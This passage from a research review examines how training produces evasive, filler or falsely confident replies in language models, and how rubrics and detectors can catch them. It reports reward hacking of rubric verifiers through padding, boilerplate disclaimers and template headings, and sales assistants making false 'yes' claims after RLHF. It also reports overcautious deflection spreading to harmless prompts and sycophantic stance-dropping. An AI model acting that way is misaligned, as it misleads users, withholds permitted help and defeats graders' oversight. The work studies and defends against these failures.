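Liang and colleagues ran a separate experiment that gives a better idea of what replaced the honest replies. They controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and a judge classified what the assistant claimed. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B.

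| Assistant's claim | Feature unknown, before RLHF | Feature unknown, after | Feature absent, before RLHF | Feature absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9 | 84.5 | 11.8 | 67.9 |
| Unknown or uncertain | 62.3 | 9.7 | 26.3 | 6.3 |
| The product lacks it | 16.8 | 5.8 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

The model mostly shifted from admitting uncertainty, or correctly answering "no", to giving a false or unsupported "yes". Some of the positive claims may have been hints, such as saying a product "may meet" the requirement, but the main result looks like false confidence rather than evasion. Llama 2 7B changed similarly.

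The incentive calculation helps explain this, since customers could see only the prices and a false claim could satisfy them as much as a true one. If a wrong answer earns 8 points instead of 2, attempting an answer scores higher than filler, however unlikely the answer is to be right. Training should therefore produce evasion mainly where graders notice wrong answers but not missing ones. DeVilling (2025) similarly argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards confident fabrication, but presents no new measurements.

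Liang and colleagues also calculated a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model privately gives to a statement and whether it tells the user that the statement is true. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its own estimates. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. It requires a claim of "true" or "false", so it can't measure evasion.

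The judge's labels are more reliable for some features than for others. To check them, 1,200 people rated 30 BullshitEval replies, with ten people rating each feature in each reply. The raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.03 for weasel words, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The judge's agreement with the majority, on a similar scale, was 0.80 for unverified claims, about 0.4 for empty rhetoric and paltering, and 0.21 for weasel words.

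The judge always matched the majority when at least 80% of the raters agreed, but those were the easiest cases. In a second check, 89–96% of individual ratings agreed with the judge, but the raters had just read its reasoning, which probably influenced them. The rise in unverified claims is therefore the best supported of the four, but also the least related to evasion. The large Marketplace increase in empty rhetoric is still suggestive, because the same judge labelled the replies before and after training. But the judge's errors would not cancel out if RLHF changed the style of the replies in a way that affected its labels.

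### Rewarding deflection on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately reward models for deflecting potentially harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain a refusal or suggest a safer alternative. The annotator guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) give a refusal 0 for harmlessness, even though it does no harm, unless it also offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm.

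OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an approach called safe-completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutral-sounding technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

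Under safe-completions, one reward model scores a reply's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety, risky question | Reward | Safety, harmless question | Reward |
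|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training favors the overview on the risky question and the full answer on the harmless one. But if the safety model misclassified the harmless answer as dangerous and scored it below 0.6, training would favor the overview there too. It would also favor a vague overview if the model being trained lacked the information to answer and the helpfulness model scored the overview higher than an honest abstention.

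Safe-completions are not necessarily evasive. GPT-5 begins its reply to the pyrotechnics question by saying that it can't give detailed instructions, then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data, so the user knows what is missing. However, the training teaches the model to give high-level guidance on restricted topics, and the published description does not require such a reply to say that it leaves details out. A user could then mistake a deliberately incomplete answer for the best one available.

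*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) rewards deflection more explicitly. The method trains two models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to look harmless and harmless requests to look harmful, and a defender replies to the rewritten requests. An LLM judge compares pairs of the defender's replies, preferring the more compliant one if the original request was harmless and the better deflection if it was harmful.

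The judge's instructions for harmful requests use this scale:

| Score | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Unreadable, ignores the request or answers it directly |
| 3–5 | Relevant, but little deflection, such as a refusal |
| 6–7 | Decent deflection that may reveal minor practical details |
| 8–10 | Excellent deflection that redirects, offers related knowledge or asks a clarifying question |

The instructions illustrate the scale with a request for a chocolate cake recipe. A full recipe gets 0, while a vague description of how people bake cakes gets 6. The defender's replies to harmless requests actually go to the judge that rewards compliance, but the example shows what the model would learn from any harmless request mislabelled as harmful.

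### Does the habit spread to harmless questions?

According to its developers, the early Anthropic assistant's evasiveness spread within a conversation, but *Constitutional AI* gives no rate for this. Later work has some measurements, mostly of refusals or general helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an LLM judge rated the helpfulness of each safe reply from 1 to 4. A bare refusal or an irrelevant reply got 1, safety education got 2, a partial answer or useful alternative got 3, and a full answer got 4. Safe-completion training raised the average rating by more than one point on malicious prompts and by a small but significant amount on benign ones.

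This is some evidence against a general spread of evasion. But the average could rise if refusals turned into partial answers, even while some full answers became partial. The benign prompts also all concerned safety topics, so the test doesn't cover ordinary questions like the one about Austria's voting age.

Paulus and colleagues found a clearer drawback. They measured how often the defender complied with harmless prompts from two test sets, WildJailbreak and XSTest. The WildJailbreak prompts resemble attempts to trick a model, and the XSTest prompts sound dangerous.

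| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | XSTest, before | XSTest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 69.9% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0% | 94.4% | 82.4% | 81.2% |

Llama's compliance fell by almost 29 points on prompts that looked like attacks, but rose slightly on XSTest. The habit therefore spread only to some harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama's weaker attacker, which covered fewer kinds of harmless prompt during training.

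Rewarding deflection may not be the cause, since several kinds of safety training can make a model overcautious. An earlier method that also trained an attacker and a defender reduced Llama's compliance to 72.8% on the same WildJailbreak prompts, and three other defenses left a similar Llama model's compliance between 11% and 68%. Like other tests for unnecessary refusals, the WildJailbreak test may also have missed vague replies that looked compliant.

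The defenders scored higher than before on Arena-Hard, where LLM judges compare replies to general requests. Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 and Qwen's from 55.5 to 61.3. These gains make a general collapse into evasion unlikely, but a smaller increase is still possible because LLM judges sometimes prefer vague replies. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, hardly changed, but that format leaves little room for evasion.

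### Avoiding a stance

Models can evade questions of opinion more easily than exam questions. When Liang and colleagues tested five commercial and open models on political opinions, their judge found weasel words in 36% of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o mini. These figures are only a rough guide because people agreed poorly on that label.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* measures stance more directly. The researchers tested seven models between January and May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer the newest. They sent each of 400 opinions from Reddit twice, first asking the model to comment on it as an anonymous person's opinion, and then presenting the same text as the user's own message. GPT-4.1 classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, doing some of both or taking no stance, and its labels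 matched those of human annotators fairly well.

GPT-5 took no stance on 6.9% of the anonymous opinions. When the same text came from the user, it dropped its stance on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with and 17.6% of those it had disagreed with. The researchers read the noncommittal replies and found several recurring patterns besides engaging only with the least contested point:

- restating the opinion and adding that the issue is complex, which was most common in Gemini
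- responding to the user's presumed feelings instead of the opinion, most consistently in DeepSeek-V3
- asking an open question that moved the conversation elsewhere, which the researchers noticed in GPT-5

Some of these replies may be reasonable, because someone who shares an opinion without asking a question has not necessarily requested a verdict. The anonymous version explicitly asked for the model's thoughts, while the user's version contained only the opinion. The difference in replies therefore combines the effect of replying to the person who holds the opinion with the effect of not being asked. This difference also doesn't establish that training caused the behavior, because the researchers did not compare the models before and after training.

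Another test avoids the problem with the missing question by keeping the user's message the same and changing only a note about the user's recent mood. For opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with when they were anonymous, the share of replies without a stance rose by 63.2 percentage points with a note that the user had been angry, and by 57.9 points with a note that the user had been distressed. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 opinions, so the larger increase is about 24 replies. Gemini also took no stance much more often for almost every mood, while Claude changed little. Replies without a stance expressed the strongest empathy, so a distressed user could receive a warm reply and never learn that the model had disagreed with the same opinion when it was anonymous.

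## Writing rubrics that empty replies fail

Filler pays in training only if it earns enough points. With a rubric, whoever writes the criteria largely decides how many points that is.

### One evasive reply under four scoring rules

Suppose a rubric for the question about Austria's voting age gives 4 points for stating that the age is 16, and 2 points each for a clear structure, a polite tone and advice to check the official requirements. The evasive paragraph about Austrian democracy meets the other three criteria, so it scores 6 out of 10 without giving an age.

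The author of the rubric could change the scoring in three ways:

- A gate gives 0 to any reply that states no age. The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding works similarly, but this gate looks for one specific thing.
- Heavier weight gives 7 points for the right age and 1 for each of the other criteria.
- A deduction takes 4 points from a reply that leaves out the age without saying so.

| Reply | Original | Gate | Heavier weight | Deduction |
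|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right age, with structure, politeness and advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "It is 16." (polite enough, but nothing else) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The full reply with 18 instead of 16 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Evasive paragraph | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| "I don't know, but the official requirements will say." | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The gate works best against filler, but it penalizes honest abstention just as much and leaves a wrong answer with 6 points. A model trained on it would learn to guess. Heavier weight is the only change that scores the short right answer above the long wrong one, but it still scores filler above abstention. The deduction scores abstention above filler, but it scores a wrong answer above both. A good rubric therefore needs to combine these changes and set the score for abstention separately.

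The deduction works differently from heavier weight only because it spares replies that admit the omission. Suppose it applied to every reply without the right age. If a is 1 for a reply with the right age and 0 otherwise, and s is the points for everything else, the score would be

4a + s − 4(1 − a) = 8a + s − 4

The −4 cancels out when training subtracts the group's average. What remains is a rubric with 8 points for the answer instead of 4.

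### Presence and absence

A criterion can check that a reply contains something ("States that the voting age is 16") or that it lacks something ("Contains no false statements"). Filler fails the first but passes the second, because a reply with few claims is rarely wrong. A criterion that checks for presence must name particular content to catch filler. An evasive paragraph can still meet "Discusses the voting age".

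Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort 12,956 automatically written rubric criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The last column of the table below is an inference from the descriptions of each kind of criterion.

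| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Could filler meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | No |
| A list of particular items | 17.9% | Rarely |
| Writing style and format | 11.3% | Yes |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | Yes |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | Usually |
| No false statements | 3.6% | Usually |
| A mention of the topic | 3.3% | Yes |

Filler that met every criterion marked "yes" or "usually" would earn about 32% of the weight, even from a judge that made no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' small model earned 29% before training, so skillful filler might have beaten it, though nobody tested this.

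They conclude that rubrics have too many criteria for what to include and too few for what to avoid. This explains padded replies well, but adding criteria for what to avoid could make a rubric more generous to empty replies if avoiding a fault earns points. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and gives none for avoiding them. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored the same replies from the untrained model, this time giving points for avoiding faults, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

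### Two ways to exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. During training, an LLM judge called the verifier checked each reply against its rubric. Three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies separately. This let the researchers distinguish verifier errors, where the verifier credits criteria that a reply doesn't meet, from gaps in the rubric, which lead to inaccurate scores even when the verifier applies every criterion correctly.

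To estimate verifier errors, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel judges. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. The better verifier therefore gave much less undeserved credit, but still gave some. The panel can also be wrong, since its members agreed with human experts only about as well as gpt-oss-120b did.

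Two kinds of verifier error would help an evasive reply pass. In 21% of the 53,447 errors, the verifier accepted a reply that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim. In another 18%, the verifier inferred a claim that the reply never made. The most common error, at 33%, was accepting a reply that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which suggests writing one requirement per criterion. A language model sorted these errors. They come from replies with plenty of content, so they don't show how often a verifier would pass a reply with none.

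The gaps in the rubric caused a different problem. After medical training with the stronger verifier, panel judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. They rated the trained model higher for completeness (5.6 out of 7, up from 4.6) but lower for accuracy (4.0, down from 4.9), relevance (4.8, down from 5.9) and conciseness (2.8, down from 5.7).

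The judges without the rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate reply. Those instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench, where the average overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

The trained model learned to pad its replies with content rather than leave them empty. They grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. A gate that checks whether a reply contains an answer would not stop this.

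Some of the growth looks like boilerplate. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that replies met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain for any kind of criterion, while the share for specific statements rose from 21% to 34%. Disclaimers made up 8% of the weight but about a fifth of the total improvement. Judges without the rubric rated the replies no safer than before training (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.8), so the extra disclaimers probably added little. Mahmoud and colleagues did not check how generic the disclaimers were.

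Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a clearer case of empty text when they trained Qwen3 models on rubrics from the same collection. Late in training, the replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria for structure but added little. On science questions, every late reply ran to the maximum length. Real training produced this filler without anyone requesting it, but they don't report how much of the text was empty. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a related problem, in which models repeat a rubric's key words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing what it requires. They present this as a synthesis of earlier research.

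### Randomly dropping criteria

Yang and colleagues attribute the empty headings to criteria that never change. If "well organized" earns points on every prompt at every training step, a model can learn one template that always earns them. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random selection of criteria, usually 30–50%, each time it scores a group of replies. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template then earns points only some of the time, but a reply that is better in many respects still tends to score higher.

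GPT-4o mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded replies to questions from other test sets. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training.

| Model size | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
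| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2%, which gives the largest medical gain in the table, and the second scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout.

On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model also improved most on criteria that require substance. The share of criteria it met rose by 14 points for those asking for a comparison and 12 points for those asking for limitations, but only about 4 points for those asking for an example. We would expect this pattern if dropout discouraged templates.

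Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the same model peaked at 67.5% on science early in training, while with dropout it scored 57.4% later in training. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, but finding the peak requires regular grading by the stronger judge, whose prices are at least 20 times as high. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

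Random dropping is less effective when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all reward headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. However, the 2.8 comes from the second pair of runs of that same medical model, and in the first pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

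### Checking the answer with a program

A program can check some criteria more reliably than a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. A language model copies the answer out of the reply, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The language model sees neither the image nor the reference answer, so it can't fill in an answer that the reply never gave.

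To test this, the researchers wrote 250 replies that reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer. The grader gave undeserved credit in 11.5% of its checks on these replies, compared with 15.1% when a judge did the comparison itself. Showing the grader the reference answer raised its rate to 15.7%. Irrelevant replies rarely got credit under either method (1.5% and 1.9%). The replies without a final answer are a fairly good stand-in for evasion because they stay on topic and may mention the right answer, but the researchers constructed them for the test.

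The same method labels each criterion as essential or additional. It then applies a gate that gives 0 to any reply that fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so good style can't make up for a missing answer. Across 15 tests, models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models rewarded only for the final answer. Yu and colleagues did not test the gate separately, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

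### Detecting exploitation during training

Another option is to watch the training samples and stop when the model starts exploiting the judge. Detectors for this are hard to test on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding a known flaw to the judge. Its test environment, CHERRL, gives a bonus for a useless feature such as particular words, self-praise or a blessing. Some of these features, such as the blessing, are strictly filler because they fit any question.

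The model, Qwen3 4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the bonus. The agent compared early and late replies and found the exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Every run contained an exploit, so the test could not measure false alarms. The agent only detects exploitation, so its measured benefit is earlier warning rather than better replies. Nobody has tested it on a judge that rewards vagueness.

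Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write replies with the rubric, then measure the probability it assigns to those replies without the rubric. This probability rises while the model is learning what the rubric requires. It stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

### Writing criteria for each prompt

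Criteria written for a particular prompt should be harder to satisfy with a template. The Rubric Dropout results fit this idea, but none of these experiments measured the gain by replacing only the generic criteria with specific ones. The padded medical replies also came from training on rubrics written for each prompt, with half the weight on specific statements.

One of those rubrics shows why specific criteria should also be limited to what the user wanted, rather than cover everything a long reply might contain. The user asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of three anatomical factors and two uses of each medical name for the injury. Someone who replied "Usually between 1 and 4, most often at 2 or 3" would answer the question but meet only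 about four of the criteria. Two of those four are for being brief and keeping to the age range, which is almost impossible for a reply that meets the rest.

### How a rubric can mislead a judge

Detailed rubrics can also distort a judge's verdicts. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on pairs of replies in which the better reply was known. Giving the judges a rubric changed their accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 points. They then had a model rewrite the worse replies to appeal to the rubric. On these pairs, all six judges were less accurate with the rubric than without it, by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

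The losses are small, but the researchers identified two causes that matter for evasion. Judges tend to overlook faults that the rubric doesn't mention, so a rubric with no criterion for answering the question may make evasion harder to notice. Judges also tend to score every criterion similarly, so good structure and tone could raise the score for content.

Judges may also miss problems when they apply a long rubric all at once. When Li and colleagues had judges look for up to 20 planted problems in role-play dialogues, the judges found at most about 15 if they checked everything together. Checking each aspect separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two problems in replies that had none. Mahmoud and colleagues found little benefit from separate checks, which changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. A separate check therefore makes sense for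 the requested information, but perhaps not for every minor criterion.

The wording and order of criteria matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that some judges favor the first score option in a list and others the last, and that the order of the criteria also affects scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduces the error for most judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favor replies from their own model family even on criteria that a program could check. This bias is stronger for criteria that subtract points, so a deduction for omission needs a judge from a different family than the model being graded. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks, but that irrelevant criteria make the grading of code worse.

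### A rubric for a hard dialogue question

Suppose a user is choosing between two heating systems. System A costs €3,000 to install and €900 a year to run, and system B costs €6,000 to install and €500 a year to run. The user asks what each would cost over ten years, and the model replies that running costs matter as well as the purchase price. The user then asks, "Which one should I choose, and why?"

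The user wants a choice and a reason. The first question also hasn't been answered yet, and the answer is €12,000 for A and €11,000 for B. B becomes cheaper after seven and a half years, so the right choice depends on how long the user will stay in the house, which the user hasn't said.

The judge starts by copying out the words that make the choice, if there are any, and assigns one outcome.

| What the reply does | Outcome | Points for the current question |
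|---|---|---|
| Chooses a system, or says when each is cheaper | Answer | 0 to 7 |
| Asks how long the user will stay and explains why it matters | Justified clarifying question | 5 |
| Asks for something already known or irrelevant to the choice | Unjustified clarifying question | 0 |
| Says it cannot tell which is better | Abstention | A separate value, fixed in advance |
| None of these | Evasion | 0 |

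An answer earns 4 points if the choice fits the costs. Only an answer that earns those 4 points can earn 2 more for a reason that weighs the installation price against the running costs, and 1 for clear wording. The clarifying question gets 5 points instead of 7 because the model could have explained, without waiting for a reply, when each system is cheaper.

The judge separately lists the user's earlier questions and marks any that the model has not answered and the user has not dropped. Here, the reply earns 3 points for giving both ten-year totals, however it scores on the current question. Without this check, the model could avoid a question once and lose no points for it later.

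| Reply | Outcome | Current question | Earlier question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B. It costs €11,000 over ten years and A costs €12,000, but A is cheaper if you move within seven years." | Answer | 7 | 3 |
| "B, because it costs less to run." | Answer | 5 | 0 |
| "Over ten years, A costs €12,000 and B €11,000. How long will you stay? B takes years to pay off." | Justified clarifying question | 5 | 3 |
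| "I can't tell which is better for you." | Abstention | Separate value | 0 |
| "A, because it is cheaper over ten years." | Answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Both systems have real strengths, and the best choice depends on your budget and priorities." | Evasion | 0 | 0 |

The second reply loses 2 points because it ignores B's higher installation price. The last reply is polite, clear and true, and would have scored well on a rubric that rewarded those qualities separately. The harder test for human raters, removing the requested information from a good reply, can also be used to check a rubric. If the best reply still earns points after its choice and totals are removed, a criterion rewards something other than an answer.

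## Detecting evasive replies automatically

Rubrics catch evasion when someone has written criteria for each question. To find evasive replies among thousands of ordinary conversations, developers need a procedure that works on any question and an estimate of how often it is wrong.

### A procedure for any question

A judge, human or machine, can check a reply in five steps:

1. Split the user's message into separate questions.
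2. For each question, write down the requested information, such as a date or a yes or no, before reading the reply.
3. Copy out the words in the reply that come closest to supplying it.
4. Mark the information as present, partial or absent. It is present if a reader could restate it from those words without guessing.
5. If anything is missing, check whether the reply admits this. A reply that does is an open non-answer, and one that doesn't is an evasion. The judge can then choose a finer label.

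Suppose a user asks, "Can I take my dog on the night train from Vienna to Rome, and what does it cost?" The model replies, "Taking a dog on a night train can be a lovely way to travel if you plan ahead. Rail companies usually charge a supplement, and many ask for a leash and a muzzle. Pack water and a familiar blanket, and check the conditions before you book."

| Step | Are dogs allowed? | What does it cost? |
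|---|---|---|
| Requested information | Yes or no, for this train | A price |
| Closest words in the reply | "Rail companies usually charge a supplement" | The same words |
| Present, partial or absent? | Absent, since other trains' rules don't settle it | Absent, since there is no amount |
| Does the reply admit the gap? | No | No |

The reply is therefore an evasion. The advice to check the conditions comes closest to an admission, but it would be just as sensible after a full answer. The more specific label is harder to choose, because the reply is vague about the fare ("general") and then moves on to packing ("deflection"). A developer who only wants to count evasive replies doesn't need to choose between the two.

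Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, tested a similar sequence on about 2,000 answers from US presidents. GPT-5.2 had to identify the core request, decide whether the answer supplied it (yes, partly or no), and then choose labels. This raised accuracy modestly over a prompt that only asked for labels, from 59% to 60% on the three levels of clarity and from 28% to 34% on the nine labels. Adding worked examples gave 64% and 32%. The prompt did not require the model to quote the words it relied on. Doing so might help more, because separating extraction from judgment reduced undeserved credit in Yu and colleagues' tests on images.

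Splitting the message can also introduce errors. Thomas and colleagues had ChatGPT split the presidents' multi-part questions and had people check the results. Ștefan and Nisioi considered AI models too unreliable for this and dropped 2,053 multi-part entries from their Romanian data, which a developer checking real conversations can't do.

### Detectors for political interviews

SemEval-2026 Task 6, the competition on presidential interviews, tested how well software can label evasive replies. The data come from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Teams had 3,448 labelled answers for training and 308 for public testing. The final ranking used another 237, whose labels were hidden.

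The classes are uneven. In the training data, 59% of answers are ambivalent, 31% are clear replies and 10% are clear non-replies. Dodging makes up about 21%, and partial answers make up 2%. In the hidden set, 49% of answers are ambivalent.

*CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) reports that annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), but they agreed much less when distinguishing "general" from "implicit" (0.43).

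The competition scored systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that labels every answer ambivalent is right 67% of the time on the public test but gets a macro-F1 of only 0.27. As *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains, a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label, which makes the scoring somewhat lenient.

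Most teams either fine-tuned encoders, which are fairly small language models that label text instead of writing it, or prompted large language models. The second-placed system, *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), has GPT-5.2 label each answer and then reconsider its less confident labels, checking answers it labeled clear for ambiguity and those it labeled ambivalent for directness. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that a prompt with 27 examples beat the team's own encoders. The table gives scores on the hidden set.

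| System | Method | Three levels | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI (winner) | Prompts in three stages | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| *AsymVerify* | GPT-5.2 with second looks | 0.85 | – |
| Tzouvaras and colleagues | Two prompted models that vote | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| *CLaC* | Prompt with 27 examples | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| *SG-UniBuc-NLP* | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Sage and Greco | GPT-5.2, one prompt, no examples | 0.74 | 0.50 |
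| Sage and Greco | Fine-tuned encoders | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The top five systems on the three levels all prompted large models, while the best system built only on encoders scored 0.81. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 with one plain prompt and 0.85 with second looks, so prompting a large model does not by itself explain the lead. On the public test, Sage and Greco's best encoder beat GPT-5.2 by 0.66 to 0.63. Ștefan and Nisioi later trained an encoder on both sets of labels together, and it scored 0.71 on the same test, against 0.70 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 led on the nine labels by 0.63 to 0.57. Encoders are therefore a reasonable, cheap choice for a coarse check if a developer has thousands of labelled examples.

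TeleAI's winning system first chose among the nine labels, then derived the clarity level from its choice. Thomas and colleagues credit much of its success to this order, but the benefit was less clear in controlled comparisons. Sage and Greco's encoders did about equally well whether they predicted clarity directly or predicted the labels first. In Ștefan and Nisioi's English tests, predicting the labels first raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.70 to 0.76 but lowered Gemma 4's from 0.72 to 0.66.

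The winner's lead also depends on which baseline one uses. The organizers first reported baselines of 0.68 on both tasks, which made the best nine-label result look like a tie with the baseline. According to Tran and Dinh, the revised baselines are 0.82 on the three levels and 0.57 on the nine labels. TeleAI's leads are then 7 and 11 points.

### Which mistakes matter

Most errors confuse clear answers with ambivalent ones. On the hidden set, Syed and Pedersen's encoder labelled 20 of 117 ambivalent answers clear and 16 of 85 clear answers ambivalent, but it mistook none of the 35 clear non-replies for clear answers. Hedging caused errors in both directions. The encoder labelled direct answers ambivalent when they contained phrases like "I believe", and it labelled answers clear when they made one concrete claim and then undercut it with qualifications. Some of these errors occur on answers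 that human annotators also disagree about. Tzouvaras and colleagues' system misclassified 11% of the answers on which all three annotators agreed and 33% of those on which only two did.

Tran and Dinh's best system labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit, which is harmless when the goal is to find evasive replies. But it recognized only 19% of dodges, and it labelled 26% of the dodges it got wrong as implicit, so it counted complete non-answers as answers. Both mistakes lower the nine-label score, but only the harmless one lowers the three-level score, because dodges and implicit answers both count as ambivalent. Neither score, 0.89 or 0.68, therefore shows how many non-answers a detector would miss if it only had to separate answers from non-answers.

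### Executives on earnings calls

Accounting researchers studied non-answers well before language models could label them, using earnings calls, where company executives discuss results and take questions from financial analysts. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen found in 2010 that investors take silence as a bad sign, which presumably gives executives a reason to say something that sounds like an answer. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina estimated in 2021 that about 11% of analysts' questions get non-answers. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) summarizes this work and adds a much larger dataset, with 84,000 training examples and 1,000 test cases.

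They sort answers into three classes. A direct answer fully addresses the question, an intermediate one gives related context but sidesteps the specific request, and a fully evasive one ignores the question, goes off topic or openly refuses. The names are a little misleading here, because an open refusal, such as an executive saying "I probably can't give you too much of a sneak preview" of new products, counts as fully evasive. Most answers that only appear responsive belong in the intermediate class.

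Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the training examples separately. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 60,000 examples on which the two models agreed. They then trained it further on 24,000 examples that included harder cases. Where the two models had disagreed, three judges (the same two models and GPT-5.2) each chose the better label, and the researchers used the majority's choice. They shuffled the order of the two labels because judges can favor a label for its position. The resulting detector, Eva-4B, scored 84.9% on the test. A version that used only Opus's labels in the second stage scored 80.6%, so the vote probably removed some of Opus's biases.

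One human annotator labelled all 1,000 test cases, which are split evenly among the classes. A second checked 100 of them and agreed on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate class.

| Model | Fully evasive | Intermediate | Direct | Average (macro-F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
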